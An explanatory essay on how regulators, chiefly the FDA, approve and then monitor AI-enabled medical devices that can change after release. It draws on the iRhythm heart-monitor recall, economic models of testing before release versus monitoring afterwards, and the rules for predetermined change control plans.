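# Premarket approval and postmarket oversight of AI systems that keep learning

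## What do regulators check before and after a product is sold, and why are learning systems hard to fit in?

Governments regulate many products both before and after they go on sale. In premarket review, a regulator, an outside body or the maker itself assesses the product. Postmarket oversight covers the product once it is in use, through monitoring, incident reporting, correction and, in bad cases, withdrawal. This arrangement assumes that the product in use is still the one that passed the assessment. A hip implant made five years after approval, for example, should match the one the regulator examined. Software built with machine learning may not match the version that was assessed, because its maker can retrain it on new data after release, and some systems can keep learning from the cases they process in use.

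Medical device regulators have worked on this problem for longer than most other regulators. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI-enabled devices going back to 1995. All of them passed through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. A more recent count, in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that 78% of such devices are in radiology.

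### The routes to market

An American device maker has three main routes to market. Most use 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, called the predicate, and the FDA then "clears" the new device. The De Novo route is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate, so the maker has to show safety and effectiveness without that comparison. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for the highest-risk class, and the maker must prove that the particular device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

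According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, nearly all AI devices are cleared through 510(k), which does not require a prospective test on people. A device can therefore be cleared by comparison to an earlier device, or predicate, that was itself cleared by comparison to another, with little clinical evidence for any of them.

The equivalent step in the European Union is conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. Makers of simple products do this themselves. For riskier products, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, examines the product and the maker's documents. These bodies have been short of capacity. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a tracker in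 which only seven of 35 notified bodies offered an audit within a year as of July 2023. A maker that needs a new assessment for every update has to wait again each time.

### A heart monitor, from submission to recall

The Zio AT, made by iRhythm Technologies of San Francisco, is a chest patch that patients wear for up to 14 days. It records the heart's electrical activity and sends suspicious stretches through a wireless gateway to a monitoring centre. There the company's ZEUS software looks for irregular rhythms, and technicians check the results before a report goes to the doctor. *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning* (Philpott, 2024) describes the software as AI-powered.

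The FDA received iRhythm's submission on 15 December 2016 and cleared the device on 2 June 2017, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The file, reproduced by the device-software firm Innolitics as *K163512 · iRhythm Technologies, Inc. · QYX · Jun 2, 2017 · Cardiovascular*, lists two predicates, an earlier iRhythm patch and a Medtronic monitor. The evidence came from bench tests of the hardware, firmware, software and electrical safety, plus figures for how well the automated analysis detected arrhythmias. According to Innolitics' summary, iRhythm did no clinical testing. The FDA's 2017 clearance letter listed the device as a "medical magnetic tape recorder", though the file also listed it as a programmable diagnostic computer and an arrhythmia detector. *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024), based on interviews with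 five practitioners including a UK device regulator, found that the rules for medical devices developed mainly around hardware.

The clearance covered a particular version of the product for its intended use (the use for which the maker offers it), which was long-term monitoring of adults who were not in critical care.

The fullest public account of what followed is the FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023), a warning letter to the company's chief executive. According to the FDA, iRhythm had been advertising the monitor for "high-risk patients" and "near real-time monitoring", which amounted to a new intended use. In September 2019 the company had also adjusted one of the device's algorithms based on available data, and recorded that there were "no changes to the algorithm that would significantly affect any clinical outcome". The FDA disagreed. It wrote that such a change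 could lead to missed or false detections, and that only clinical data from patients could show that performance had held up. In its view, the company should have filed a new 510(k).

The letter also describes a more serious problem, unrelated to the 2019 adjustment. The patch would transmit at most 100 patient-triggered events and 500 software-detected ones before it stopped sending, and the labelling did not warn doctors of the limit. iRhythm had received complaints about this since at least 2019. Among them the FDA found two deaths, as well as significant arrhythmias that were never reported to a physician. The FDA linked these cases to the transmission limit, which is a weaker claim than saying the limit caused the deaths. iRhythm replied that this was a design limitation, not a defect.

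Postmarket oversight is supposed to uncover such things. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE. Health professionals may report too. In Europe, manufacturers must issue field safety notices when they take corrective action. In this case, the FDA found that iRhythm had missed the 30-day reporting deadline for both deaths, according to Cardiovascular Business. Much of what happened became known only when inspectors visited the company's plant in Cypress, California, between 25 July and 12 August 2022 and read its complaint files. On their FDA inspection form, they cited an October 2021 complaint about a patient who died while wearing the monitor and whose clinic did not receive the immediate notification the company had promised.

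A recall came next. In the US, a recall can mean correcting a product as well as removing it, and the company usually starts it; the FDA has seldom had to order one. The agency reviews the company's plan and grades the risk from Class I, the most serious, to Class III. iRhythm began its Class II recall in September 2022 (on the 1st according to the warning letter, on the 28th according to RegDataLab's *Z-0183-2023 Class II Ongoing*, a copy of the agency's recall data). The recall consisted of an update to the manual and the patient leaflet. The monitor stayed on sale, as MedTech Dive noted, and iRhythm's *Zio AT® Safety Information* now states the transmission limit. In October 2024 the FDA (2024) cleared a set of changes that the company had made to the patch and gateway since 2017, again based on bench tests alone.

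The inspection came almost three years after the change to the algorithm. The 510(k) system lets the maker decide first whether a change needs review. This maker had decided that its change was too small, and no outsider was in a position to disagree until the inspection. Such disputes are common. Of the twelve device warning letters from April to June 2026 that the FDA had posted by early September, six concerned modifications that in the FDA's view needed a new 510(k), according to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026). That count includes devices without AI.

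Recalls of AI devices are fairly rare. Ren and colleagues found 43 among the 903 devices they studied, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. The low rate could mean either that the devices are good or that few people are looking for problems.

### The update problem

iRhythm's software was a locked system, one whose trained parameters stay fixed after approval unless the maker releases a new version. An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after release through retraining, learning from use or stored memory. In Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, a short article in *Science*, the choice that adaptive systems force on a regulator got the name it has kept, the "update problem". Having found a system safe and effective, should the regulator authorise only the version the maker submitted, or should it authorise something that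 may go on learning?

Authorising only the submitted version keeps the evidence tied to the product, but it gives up much of the appeal of machine learning, because a system that could improve with every thousand patients has to wait for its maker to file again. Filing takes time and money, and a maker that proposes an update is admitting that the version on sale could be better. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of the AI devices on the American market had reported any update with new data, which they attribute to the cost and slowness of re-approval. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because many of these products were only a few years old and may not yet have needed an update.

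A system that changes after authorisation can expose patients to faults that did not exist when the regulator reviewed it. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that had learned to rate asthmatic patients as low risk. The correlation held in the training data but was misleading as a guide to treatment. Researchers caught the error before anyone used the model on patients. A system that keeps learning could pick up a similar error while in use on a ward, after its last formal test.

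In 2019 the FDA proposed a compromise in which makers would describe future changes in advance, an idea that has since become the predetermined change control plan. Babic and colleagues were unenthusiastic. They wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for changes that nobody had yet made. In the manuscript version of their article, they went further and argued that the distinction between locked and adaptive systems misses the central risks, which locked systems share. Examining each way a deployed system can change helps show how far they are right.

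### Five ways a deployed system can change

**The maker releases a new version.** iRhythm's adjustment of September 2019 is an example. The maker of a locked system can still retrain it, but locking ensures that changes arrive one at a time, on a date someone chose, so there is a definite version to test before it is used on patients.

Some systems keep learning at the site where they are used. Hatherley and Sparrow suggest a model that predicts which patients will need readmission and tunes itself to its own hospital's patients. Others have built wearable devices that learn to recognise dangerous drops in blood sugar in one particular person. A locked system doesn't change in this way, so it avoids some hazards specific to systems that learn in use. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that trains on new cases overwrites what it had learned from old ones and suddenly performs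 badly. Another is data poisoning. An attacker who feeds a false image to a locked system can spoil one answer, but the same attack on a system that learns from its inputs may spoil all its later answers.

**Its memory, prompts or tools change.** Suppose a hospital uses an assistant built on a large language model to draft discharge letters. Even if nobody retrains the model, the drafts will change if the hospital rewrites the assistant's standing instructions, connects it to a different drug database or lets it store and consult notes on earlier cases. An assistant that accumulates notes has adaptive behaviour even though its parameters are locked, so a rule that applied only to retraining would not cover it.

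**A supplier changes the model underneath.** The same assistant probably runs on a foundation model, a large model trained for general use on which other companies build products. If the supplier swaps in a newer model, the assistant may answer differently on Tuesday from how it answered on Monday, though its maker has done nothing and may not know what is different. Locking helps only if it reaches down to the supplier: the maker has to hold its own copy of the model or have a contract that fixes the version. (Where the supplier is the developer of a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability of its time, it has obligations of its own.)

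**A locked system can become less accurate when the conditions around it change.** González and colleagues give the example of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on chest scans. Its accuracy can fall when the hospital buys a new scanner, changes how it reconstructs images, or begins to see different patients, even though the model is identical to the one that passed its tests. This is one form of drift, the general name for change over time in a system's performance or behaviour. Statisticians distinguish covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, from concept drift, where the same input comes to call for a different answer. A locked system is vulnerable to both, and is arguably worse placed than an adaptive one, which has some chance of adjusting to the change.

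Locking a system prevents it from learning on site and, if the maker has arranged for it, prevents changes to the supplier's model, but other changes can still occur. Babic and colleagues therefore seem right that a regulator who insists on locked systems still has to monitor them. The distinction between locked and learning systems still matters, because with a locked system the regulator knows what it is monitoring and can rule out the model's own learning as the cause if performance falls.

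### Change over time and differences between sites

Learning on site raises a further difficulty that Hatherley and Sparrow think has received too little attention in the literature. Most discussion of adaptive systems concerns change over time, which they call diachronic evolution, where the same input gets one answer in March and another in September. But when each copy of a system learns from the hospital where it is installed, the copies also drift apart from one another, which they call synchronic variation. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment, record-keeping and staff, and even small differences in data can have large effects on what a model learns. After a while, the same scan may get different answers at two hospitals on the same day.

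A system that changes over time but stays the same at every site is still one product that a regulator can follow. If it also varies between sites, there may be no single product to approve. A premarket test of one copy is evidence about the others because the copies are the same. Incident reports rely on the same principle, since a failure at a hospital in Leeds is a warning to one in Lyon only if both run the same system. If a system updates itself monthly and separately in 200 hospitals, there will have been 2,400 new versions after a year, and the regulator will have examined only the original.

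Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that a regulator would have to monitor every copy, and that the cost might deter makers from building such systems. They add that the more copies there are, the more likely one is to fail badly and discredit the rest. Patients at one hospital could also get a worse system than patients at another under the same brand name, which raises a question of fairness.

One remedy is federated learning, in which many sites train a shared model without pooling their data. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only what the model has learned, and every site then runs the same updated version. This restores a single product, though it still changes over time. Hospitals would need computing equipment and common data formats that many of them lack. An implanted device would have to send and receive updates, which exposes it to hacking. Some of the benefit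 is also lost, because a shared model may suit a particular hospital less well than one fitted to its own patients.

When copies of a system must diverge to be useful, a regulator can hardly approve each resulting version in advance. It could instead examine how the copies learn and how far they may change. The FDA's change plans partly take this approach, while the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a change is a "substantial modification" rather than one foreseen at the first assessment.

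## When is it better to test before release, and when to watch afterwards?

Testing a product before release makes people wait for something that may well be good. Watching it after release avoids the delay, but if the product is bad, it will harm some people before anyone notices. Economists have modelled this choice for decades, mostly with accidents, drugs, aircraft and company mergers in mind. They reach different answers because they start from different assumptions, some of which fail for a system that keeps learning.

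### Safety standards and lawsuits

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of making companies careful. A regulator can set a standard that every company must meet before it operates, or courts can make companies pay for harm after it happens. In the model, companies can spend money on care to lower the chance of an accident. Each company knows how much harm its own accident would do, but the regulator knows only how that harm varies across companies.

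The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everyone, and the best choice is the level of care that suits the average risk. Companies with small risks then spend too much on care, and those with large risks spend too little. Liability avoids this problem because it lets whoever knows the risk decide how much care to take. However, a company may not have enough money to pay for the harm it does, or its victims may never sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to its source. A company that expects to pay for only part of the damage will take too little care.

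Shavell concluded that using both regulation and liability is often best. The standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard was $86.12 of spending on care. If companies had $80,000 in assets and faced a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard fell to $70. If they had $60,000 in assets and faced a 50% chance, liability added nothing and the best standard was again $86.12.

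Liability is probably a weak safeguard against many harms from AI. For example, a patient whose scan a program misread may never learn that a program was involved. But liability has an advantage in administrative cost, one of the four considerations in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984). Courts spend money only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check companies that would never have hurt anyone.

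In this model, companies know their products' risks from the start and choose only how much care to take. Nobody learns anything about a product by using it. Postmarket oversight matters largely because some faults appear only in use, so a theory of it has to include learning.

### Learning before and after release

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models learning about a product that is either good or bad, when nobody knows which. Tests before release cost money. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, perhaps faster or more slowly than before, but a bad product does harm the whole time. At any moment, the evidence implies some probability that the product is good.

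A planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would use three cut-offs for the probability that a product is good. For example, the planner might abandon a product in testing if the probability fell to 20%, release it if the probability rose to 80%, and withdraw it after release if the probability fell to 50%. With these cut-offs, a product with a 60% probability of being good should stay on sale if it has already been released, but should not yet be released if it is still in testing. A regulator who treats the two cases differently is therefore not necessarily being inconsistent.

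In the model, a company earns the same whether its product is good or bad, so without regulation it would skip the tests, release the product immediately and never withdraw it. The government can charge the company for the time a bad product spends on the market (liability), order it to withdraw the product, or control both release and withdrawal (authorisation). Under authorisation, the company still decides how long to keep testing before it gives up.

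The best combination of regulation and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. If the maker captures the whole benefit, liability for the full harm is enough, because the maker's interests then match society's. If most of the benefit goes to others, the maker has too little reason to keep testing, and liability weakens that reason further. Beyond a certain point, Henry and colleagues would drop liability and have the regulator approve earlier, and withdraw later, than a social planner would. The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether approval protects a maker from lawsuits. It decided for a medical device maker in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008, 8–1) and against a drug company in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009, 6–3).

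This is a respectable argument for lenient approval, but it assumes that a good product stays good. If the product changes between its first month and its thirtieth, some of the early evidence will describe a version no longer on sale. Henry and colleagues also assume that all test results become public and that the regulator wants what is best for society.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator that can either allow an activity or block it. The model leaves out testing before release, so nobody learns what the activity does until a company tries it, and undoing it later has a cost. In this model, the regulator should block the activity only if its expected effect is negative and the cost of undoing it exceeds a certain threshold. Below that threshold, even an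 activity with a negative expected effect can be worth allowing, because the regulator can stop it if it turns out badly and let it continue if it turns out well. The threshold rises with the uncertainty about the effect and with the length of time over which society can use what it learns.

Software releases can be harder to reverse than they look. A maker can restore the previous version, but that does not bring back a patient who died after a missed alert, and a company that has published a model's parameters cannot recall the copies.

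In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied irreversibility across a whole economy, with generative AI in mind. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and if it does, some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming. A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of disaster, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the damage it would then suffer.

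Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting in the sectors where the damage would be smallest. If the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20% chance that a disaster was coming, an average wait of 20 years if it was, and a 50% chance that a sector could not switch back. Full adoption took about 40 years if the technology added 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it added 1.8. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and the figures don't show how fast a hospital should adopt a scan reader.

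The case for waiting depends partly on whether society can learn about the danger without wider use of the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology, so waiting is informative. Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume that only use reveals the effects, so society learns nothing by waiting. AI systems seem to lie between the two. A laboratory can find out before release whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but a fault that appears only with one hospital's scanners may not show until that hospital installs the system. The more a fault depends on local conditions, the stronger the case for a small release over waiting.

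### A worked example

The small model below illustrates the trade-off. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from any of these papers.

Suppose that a new system is harmful with probability *q*. A test would delay release by *T* months and catch a share *s* of harmful systems. A good system yields a benefit of *b* a month. A harmful one does damage of *h* a month for the *D* months until someone detects it and switches it off, and also causes an irreversible loss *L*. Releasing a harmful system therefore does total harm of *hD* + *L*.

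Testing avoids that cost when the system is harmful and the test catches it, which has probability *q* × *s*. It costs *T* months of benefit when the system is good, which has probability 1 − *q*. Testing first pays when:

*q* · *s* · (*hD* + *L*) > (1 − *q*) · *b* · *T*

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being harmful, a six-month test catches 80% of harmful systems, and *b* = 1, *h* = 5 and *D* = 4. If there is no irreversible loss (*L* = 0), testing prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × (5 × 4) = 1.6 in harm but gives up an average of 0.9 × 1 × 6 = 5.4 in benefits, so it is better to release the system and watch it. If *L* is 100, testing prevents an average of 9.6 in harm and gives up the same 5.4 in benefits, so it is better to test. The harm prevented equals the benefits given up when *L* is 47.5.

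Slow detection can also make testing before release the better choice. With no irreversible loss, this happens once detection takes longer than 13.5 months. A delay that long is plausible. The median recall in Ren and colleagues' count came about 15 months after authorisation, though a recall date does not show when a fault began or when somebody first noticed it.

Faster detection helps most when the harm is reversible. Cutting the detection time *D* from four months to one reduces the total loss from a harmful system from 20 to 5 if the irreversible loss *L* is zero, but only from 120 to 105 if *L* is 100. When *L* is large, a regulator who relies on monitoring will learn of the damage sooner but won't prevent most of it.

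### Systems that turn harmful after release

So far the system has been either good or harmful from the start. Suppose instead that a good system can turn harmful in use, whether through an update or through a change in its surroundings. Let λ be the chance of this in any given month. While the system is still good, each month of use carries an expected loss of:

λ(*hD* + *L*)

This loss does not depend on the test's success rate, *s*, because the fault does not yet exist when the original system is tested.

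If λ is 1% and *L* is 100, the loss is 1.2 a month, which is more than the system's benefit of 1. Over eight months, the loss would cancel the 9.6 that the initial test saved. If *L* is zero, the loss is only 0.2 a month and the system is still well worth using.

Premarket review can reduce this loss only if the approval also limits what the maker may change. The model gives a rough idea of how strict those limits should be. Suppose a change would add 0.1 units a month to the system's benefit. When a failure does 120 units of harm, the change is worth allowing only if it raises λ by less than about one in 1,200 a month. When a failure does 20 units of harm, the limit is one in 200. An update that is acceptable in a system whose mistakes are easy to correct could therefore be unacceptable in one whose mistakes are permanent.

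Testing every new version would also catch some faults, but it would delay each release. Neither approach deals with changes outside the system, such as a hospital's new scanner. For the part of λ that comes from such changes, the regulator has to rely on detecting faults faster and limiting the damage.

### What the example leaves out

Real tests sometimes reject good systems. Suppose the test wrongly fails 5% of them, and each would have been useful for 36 months. The loss from testing rises from 5.4 to about 7.0, still below the 9.6 that testing saves when *L* is 100. If the test wrongly fails more than about 13% of good systems, testing loses more than it saves. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) gives a reason to expect regulators to be too cautious. A regulator whom others will later judge in hindsight limits or delays approvals even when no new information is coming.

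The example also treats detection time as fixed, though much of it depends on the maker. iRhythm, for instance, had complaints on file for years before FDA inspectors read them. Makers can also report their test results selectively, as Malladi allows in his model, and the test then catches fewer harmful systems than it appears to.

A company can keep a regulator from learning about a product's harm by not investigating it. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) modelled a company that can divert some of its resources from developing its product to investigating possible harm. Anything it finds becomes public. The regulator can act only after release, with fines, bans and investigations of its own. They found that if the rules lead the regulator to make efficient decisions after release, the company has no reason to investigate beforehand. When the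 expected harm is modest, the regulator leaves a product whose harm is unknown on the market, so evidence of harm would only bring a fine. When the expected harm is large, evidence could save the product from a ban, but the fine would then take all the profit.

To make companies look for problems, the rules would have to distort the regulator's later decisions, for instance by capping fines when the expected harm is large. This result may be too pessimistic for software. Figueroa and colleagues had in mind products such as asbestos and tobacco, which a maker cannot easily modify after finding a problem. A software maker can often fix the fault and keep selling.

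Many makers seem to have no plan for detecting problems after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a plan for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. This is a poor starting point for the agency's proposal to accept less evidence before release in return for more afterwards, because the proposal depends on makers keeping their postmarket promises.

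A regulator that detects harm may still not act on it. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the regulator leaves a harmful activity in place if undoing it would cost more than the future harm. That can be the right decision at the time even if the regulator should have blocked the activity at the outset. Companies can take advantage of this by making reversal more expensive, as Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest Facebook did when it began to integrate its platform with WhatsApp's. Figueroa and colleagues add that political and judicial hurdles may defeat a ban when the regulator has no proof of harm. In the worked example, a ten-month gap between detection and withdrawal would raise the damage from 20 to 70. Testing would then save 5.6, just above its cost of 5.4, even with no irreversible loss.

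Finally, harm may grow with the number of users. If the monthly damage starts at 5 and doubles every month, the total after four months is 75 instead of 20, and testing saves 6.0. But a good system also gains users, which raises the loss from a delay above 5.4, so growth does not always favour testing.

One compromise is to release the system to a few users first. Whether this reduces the harm depends on why detection is slow. Suppose a tenth of the users get the system, so the damage is 0.5 a month. If detection still takes four months, perhaps because reports take that long to process, the total damage falls from 20 to 2. But if people notice the fault only after a certain number of failures, detection takes 40 months and the total is 20 again. A small release is most useful when somebody examines the early cases closely enough to find the fault from fewer of them.

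*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) provides a different argument for a cap. When a regulator does not know how a laboratory will learn about a risky technology and cannot count on honest reports, the best protection against the worst case is a fixed tax combined with a hard quota on experimentation. Below the quota, continuing adds no tax, so the laboratory stops early only if what it has learned is bad enough that the regulator would want it to stop too. The model is about research and development, but similar logic would apply to a limit on early users.

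Who gets a system first may also matter. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of frontier AI that can help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. After a public release, both sides get the new AI at once, and damage accumulates while defenders are still installing their fixes. If defenders get it first, they can start on those fixes while attackers have only the previous generation. The benefit of public release depended on the gap in capability between the two sides rather than how capable the newest AI was. Because the inputs came from a panel of language models, this result is a reason to examine the order of release, but not evidence of how much damage an early release to defenders would prevent.

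## How does the FDA authorise changes before they are made?

The FDA sets limits on later changes through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker submits the plan with its device, listing the changes it expects to make and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the maker can make those changes without filing again.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

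*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA's guidance on these plans, traces the idea to a discussion paper of April 2019, in which the agency proposed that makers of learning software should file two documents for review. In the "pre-specifications", the maker would describe what it expected to change, and in the "algorithm change protocol", how it would make and test each change. Today's plans keep both documents under different names and add an assessment of the risks.

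Congress gave the plans a basis in law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If a change is consistent with an authorised plan, the maker does not need to submit a new 510(k) or, for a device with premarket approval, a supplement. The device must stay within its intended use. The FDA may set performance requirements for changes, and may require the maker to update the labelling and to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. In a webinar for industry, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials explained that the section covers all types of device, with or without AI, and that makers could use it without waiting for further guidance.

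Under section 515C, a competitor that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must also compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed before any changes were made under the plan. Otherwise, the competitor could obtain clearance by resembling a version that no regulator had examined. The updated version can serve as a predicate once its maker has put it through a separate 510(k).

In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles for such plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence and transparent, and it should take account of the product's whole life. These principles are broad enough that most manufacturers could claim to follow them. The FDA's own guidance is much more specific about what a plan must contain.

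The FDA issued that guidance in draft in April 2023 and in final form on 4 December 2024. The draft covered only machine learning, while the final version covers AI in general. Baumhardt (2025), a specialist in device regulation, writes in the commentary *Small Change* that little else changed. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may take another approach that satisfies the statute.

The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, apparently without changing the policy. The December text was already final, although the National Law Review called it "initial guidance". The FDA's page for the new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), doesn't list any changes and describes the same three-part plan. The flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new submission is still on page 18, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on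 AI for Medical Devices*. Some of the rewording was made before the reissue. The transcript of the original in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) has "gender" in places where a later FDA copy of the December text has "sex".

### What goes into a plan

Plans are optional. A maker that wants one has to include it in a 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval submission, and a maker whose device is already on sale has to file again to add one. The FDA expects to negotiate over the plan's text. At the FDA's webinar, a questioner who had been through the process asked why a device's first authorised plan should be labelled, for example, "version 9" because of the drafts exchanged. Officials said any numbering was acceptable if everyone knew which text had been agreed. If problems with the plan remain, the maker can withdraw it, and the FDA may still authorise the device without it.

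The first part of the plan is the description of modifications, a list of specific changes with the reason for each and the performance the changed device must reach. The FDA recommends keeping the list short. A promise to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague to test. The maker also has to say how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will make each change, and whether every device on the market will get the same changes.

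The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out the changes, and has four components:

- **Data management.** The maker describes how it will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test cases away from the people developing the model. Developers who can see the test cases, or who run the same test many times, may end up fitting the model to those cases without making it better for patients. Test data should generally come from different sites from the training data. The maker also has to justify its reference standard, the best available answer for each case, which is often the judgement of several clinicians.
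- **Retraining.** The protocol identifies the parts of the model that may change and what will trigger retraining. The trigger could be a certain quantity of new data, a fixed date or evidence of drift.
- **Performance evaluation.** Before the new version exists, the maker commits itself to measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. It has to compare each new version with the original as well as with the most recent version, which guards against a series of small losses. It also has to check that the update has not damaged anything it was supposed to leave alone.
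- **Update procedures.** These cover how the maker will install the update, inform users, revise the labelling and follow the device's performance afterwards. For a device with alarms, the FDA suggests considering how to verify that they still work after the update.

The FDA recommends a table that links every listed change to a method under each of these four headings, so that a reviewer can spot a change that nobody has planned to test.

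The last part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of the planned changes. The maker compares the original device with a version containing each change on its own, explains how the planned tests will control the risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose a plan allows a maker to retrain its model and to accept images from a new scanner. Each change might pass its own test, but the retrained model could still do badly on the new scanner's images if the maker had tested it only on images from the old one.

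### Which changes are eligible

A plan covers changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Makers can already make smaller changes by documenting them internally. The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable for a plan: improvements in measured performance after retraining on the same kind of data; new sources of input or compatible equipment; and some changes in use, such as better performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. The agency decides case by case, so it may accept a change for one device but not for another.

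Its guidance includes six hypothetical devices. One is a patient monitor, discussed below. The other five show where the boundary falls.

| Hypothetical device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Runs on two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera specification | Uses a thermographic camera, or gives its analysis directly to patients |
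| Ventilator settings software | Retrained at certain sites for patients with one disorder | The same retraining, but tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Detects abnormalities more accurately | Labelled as performing better in a particular group of children |
| Feeding tube X-ray software | Finds more misplaced tubes and works with more X-ray machines | Also looks for collapsed lungs |
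| Cancer imaging system used with a drug | Processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy | Used with a different dose of the drug |

A change can perform well and still fall outside the plan. In the feeding tube example, the new function for collapsed lungs is as accurate as the original function, but the maker still has to file because the FDA has not reviewed that use.

A plan might have prevented part of the dispute over iRhythm's heart monitor, because the company and the FDA could have agreed in advance on the evidence needed for the 2019 algorithm change. But it would not have covered advertising the monitor for high-risk patients, which the FDA considered a new intended use. iRhythm would still have been the first to judge whether its change fitted the plan.

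### A patient monitor that gives too many false alarms

The FDA's most detailed example is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. The FDA left the figures in its example blank, so the ones below are invented.

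Suppose the original version detects 90% of real episodes of instability (its sensitivity). The plan sets a non-inferiority margin of two percentage points, the largest loss of performance at which a new version still counts as no worse than the old one. The test therefore has to show that the retrained model's sensitivity is above 88%, and the model also has to give significantly fewer false alarms.

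The maker retrains the model and tests it on 1,600 real episodes that the developers have not seen. The new version detects 90% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88.5% to 91.5%, all of which is above 88%. False alarms have also fallen significantly. The maker updates the labelling, informs users, records the change in its own quality system and releases the new version. Because the change is inside the plan, the maker does not have to send the FDA a new submission.

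Suppose instead that the retrained model detects 89% of the episodes. That is only one point below the original, but the interval runs from about 87.5% to 90.5%, so the test has not ruled out a loss of more than two points. The new version therefore fails, even if it has halved the number of false alarms. The plan requires the maker to record the failure and keep the change out of the device, so hospitals continue to use the old version. The maker can't simply widen the margin to three points, because changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

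Baumhardt notes that the FDA clarified in the final guidance that a failure blocks the change only if it is "unresolvable". If the maker investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, it may run the test again. Corrupted test recordings might be such a cause. Abandoning a good update for that reason would be wasteful, but the maker itself judges whether the failure can be excused, and each repeat test gives a poor version another chance to pass by luck.

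**A change outside the plan.** In another scenario, the maker retrains the model and finds that sensitivity and false alarms are the same as before. However, the model can now predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to say so in the device's indications for use. For this it needs a new submission, because the plan has no methods for testing predictions about the future. The risks may differ too, since staff could end up treating a patient who is still stable and would have remained so. (This version would also have missed the plan's original target, because false alarms had not fallen.)

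### Automatic and site-specific changes

The FDA's guidance also applies to changes that software implements automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". The agency says it will consider plans for such changes but that they add complexity. It suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go, and urges them to discuss the idea with reviewers before filing. Officials said at the webinar that the guidance also covered generative AI, though it has no recommendations specific to that technology.

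Software could in principle retrain a model overnight, run the tests in the protocol and install the new version only if it passed, but suitable test data would be hard to supply. Establishing the correct answers for new cases may require several specialists or a wait to see what happens to the patients. Using the same cases every night would avoid that work, but the system would gradually become fitted to them. A plan for continual learning therefore needs a steady supply of fresh, reliable test data, which may be harder to arrange than the learning itself.

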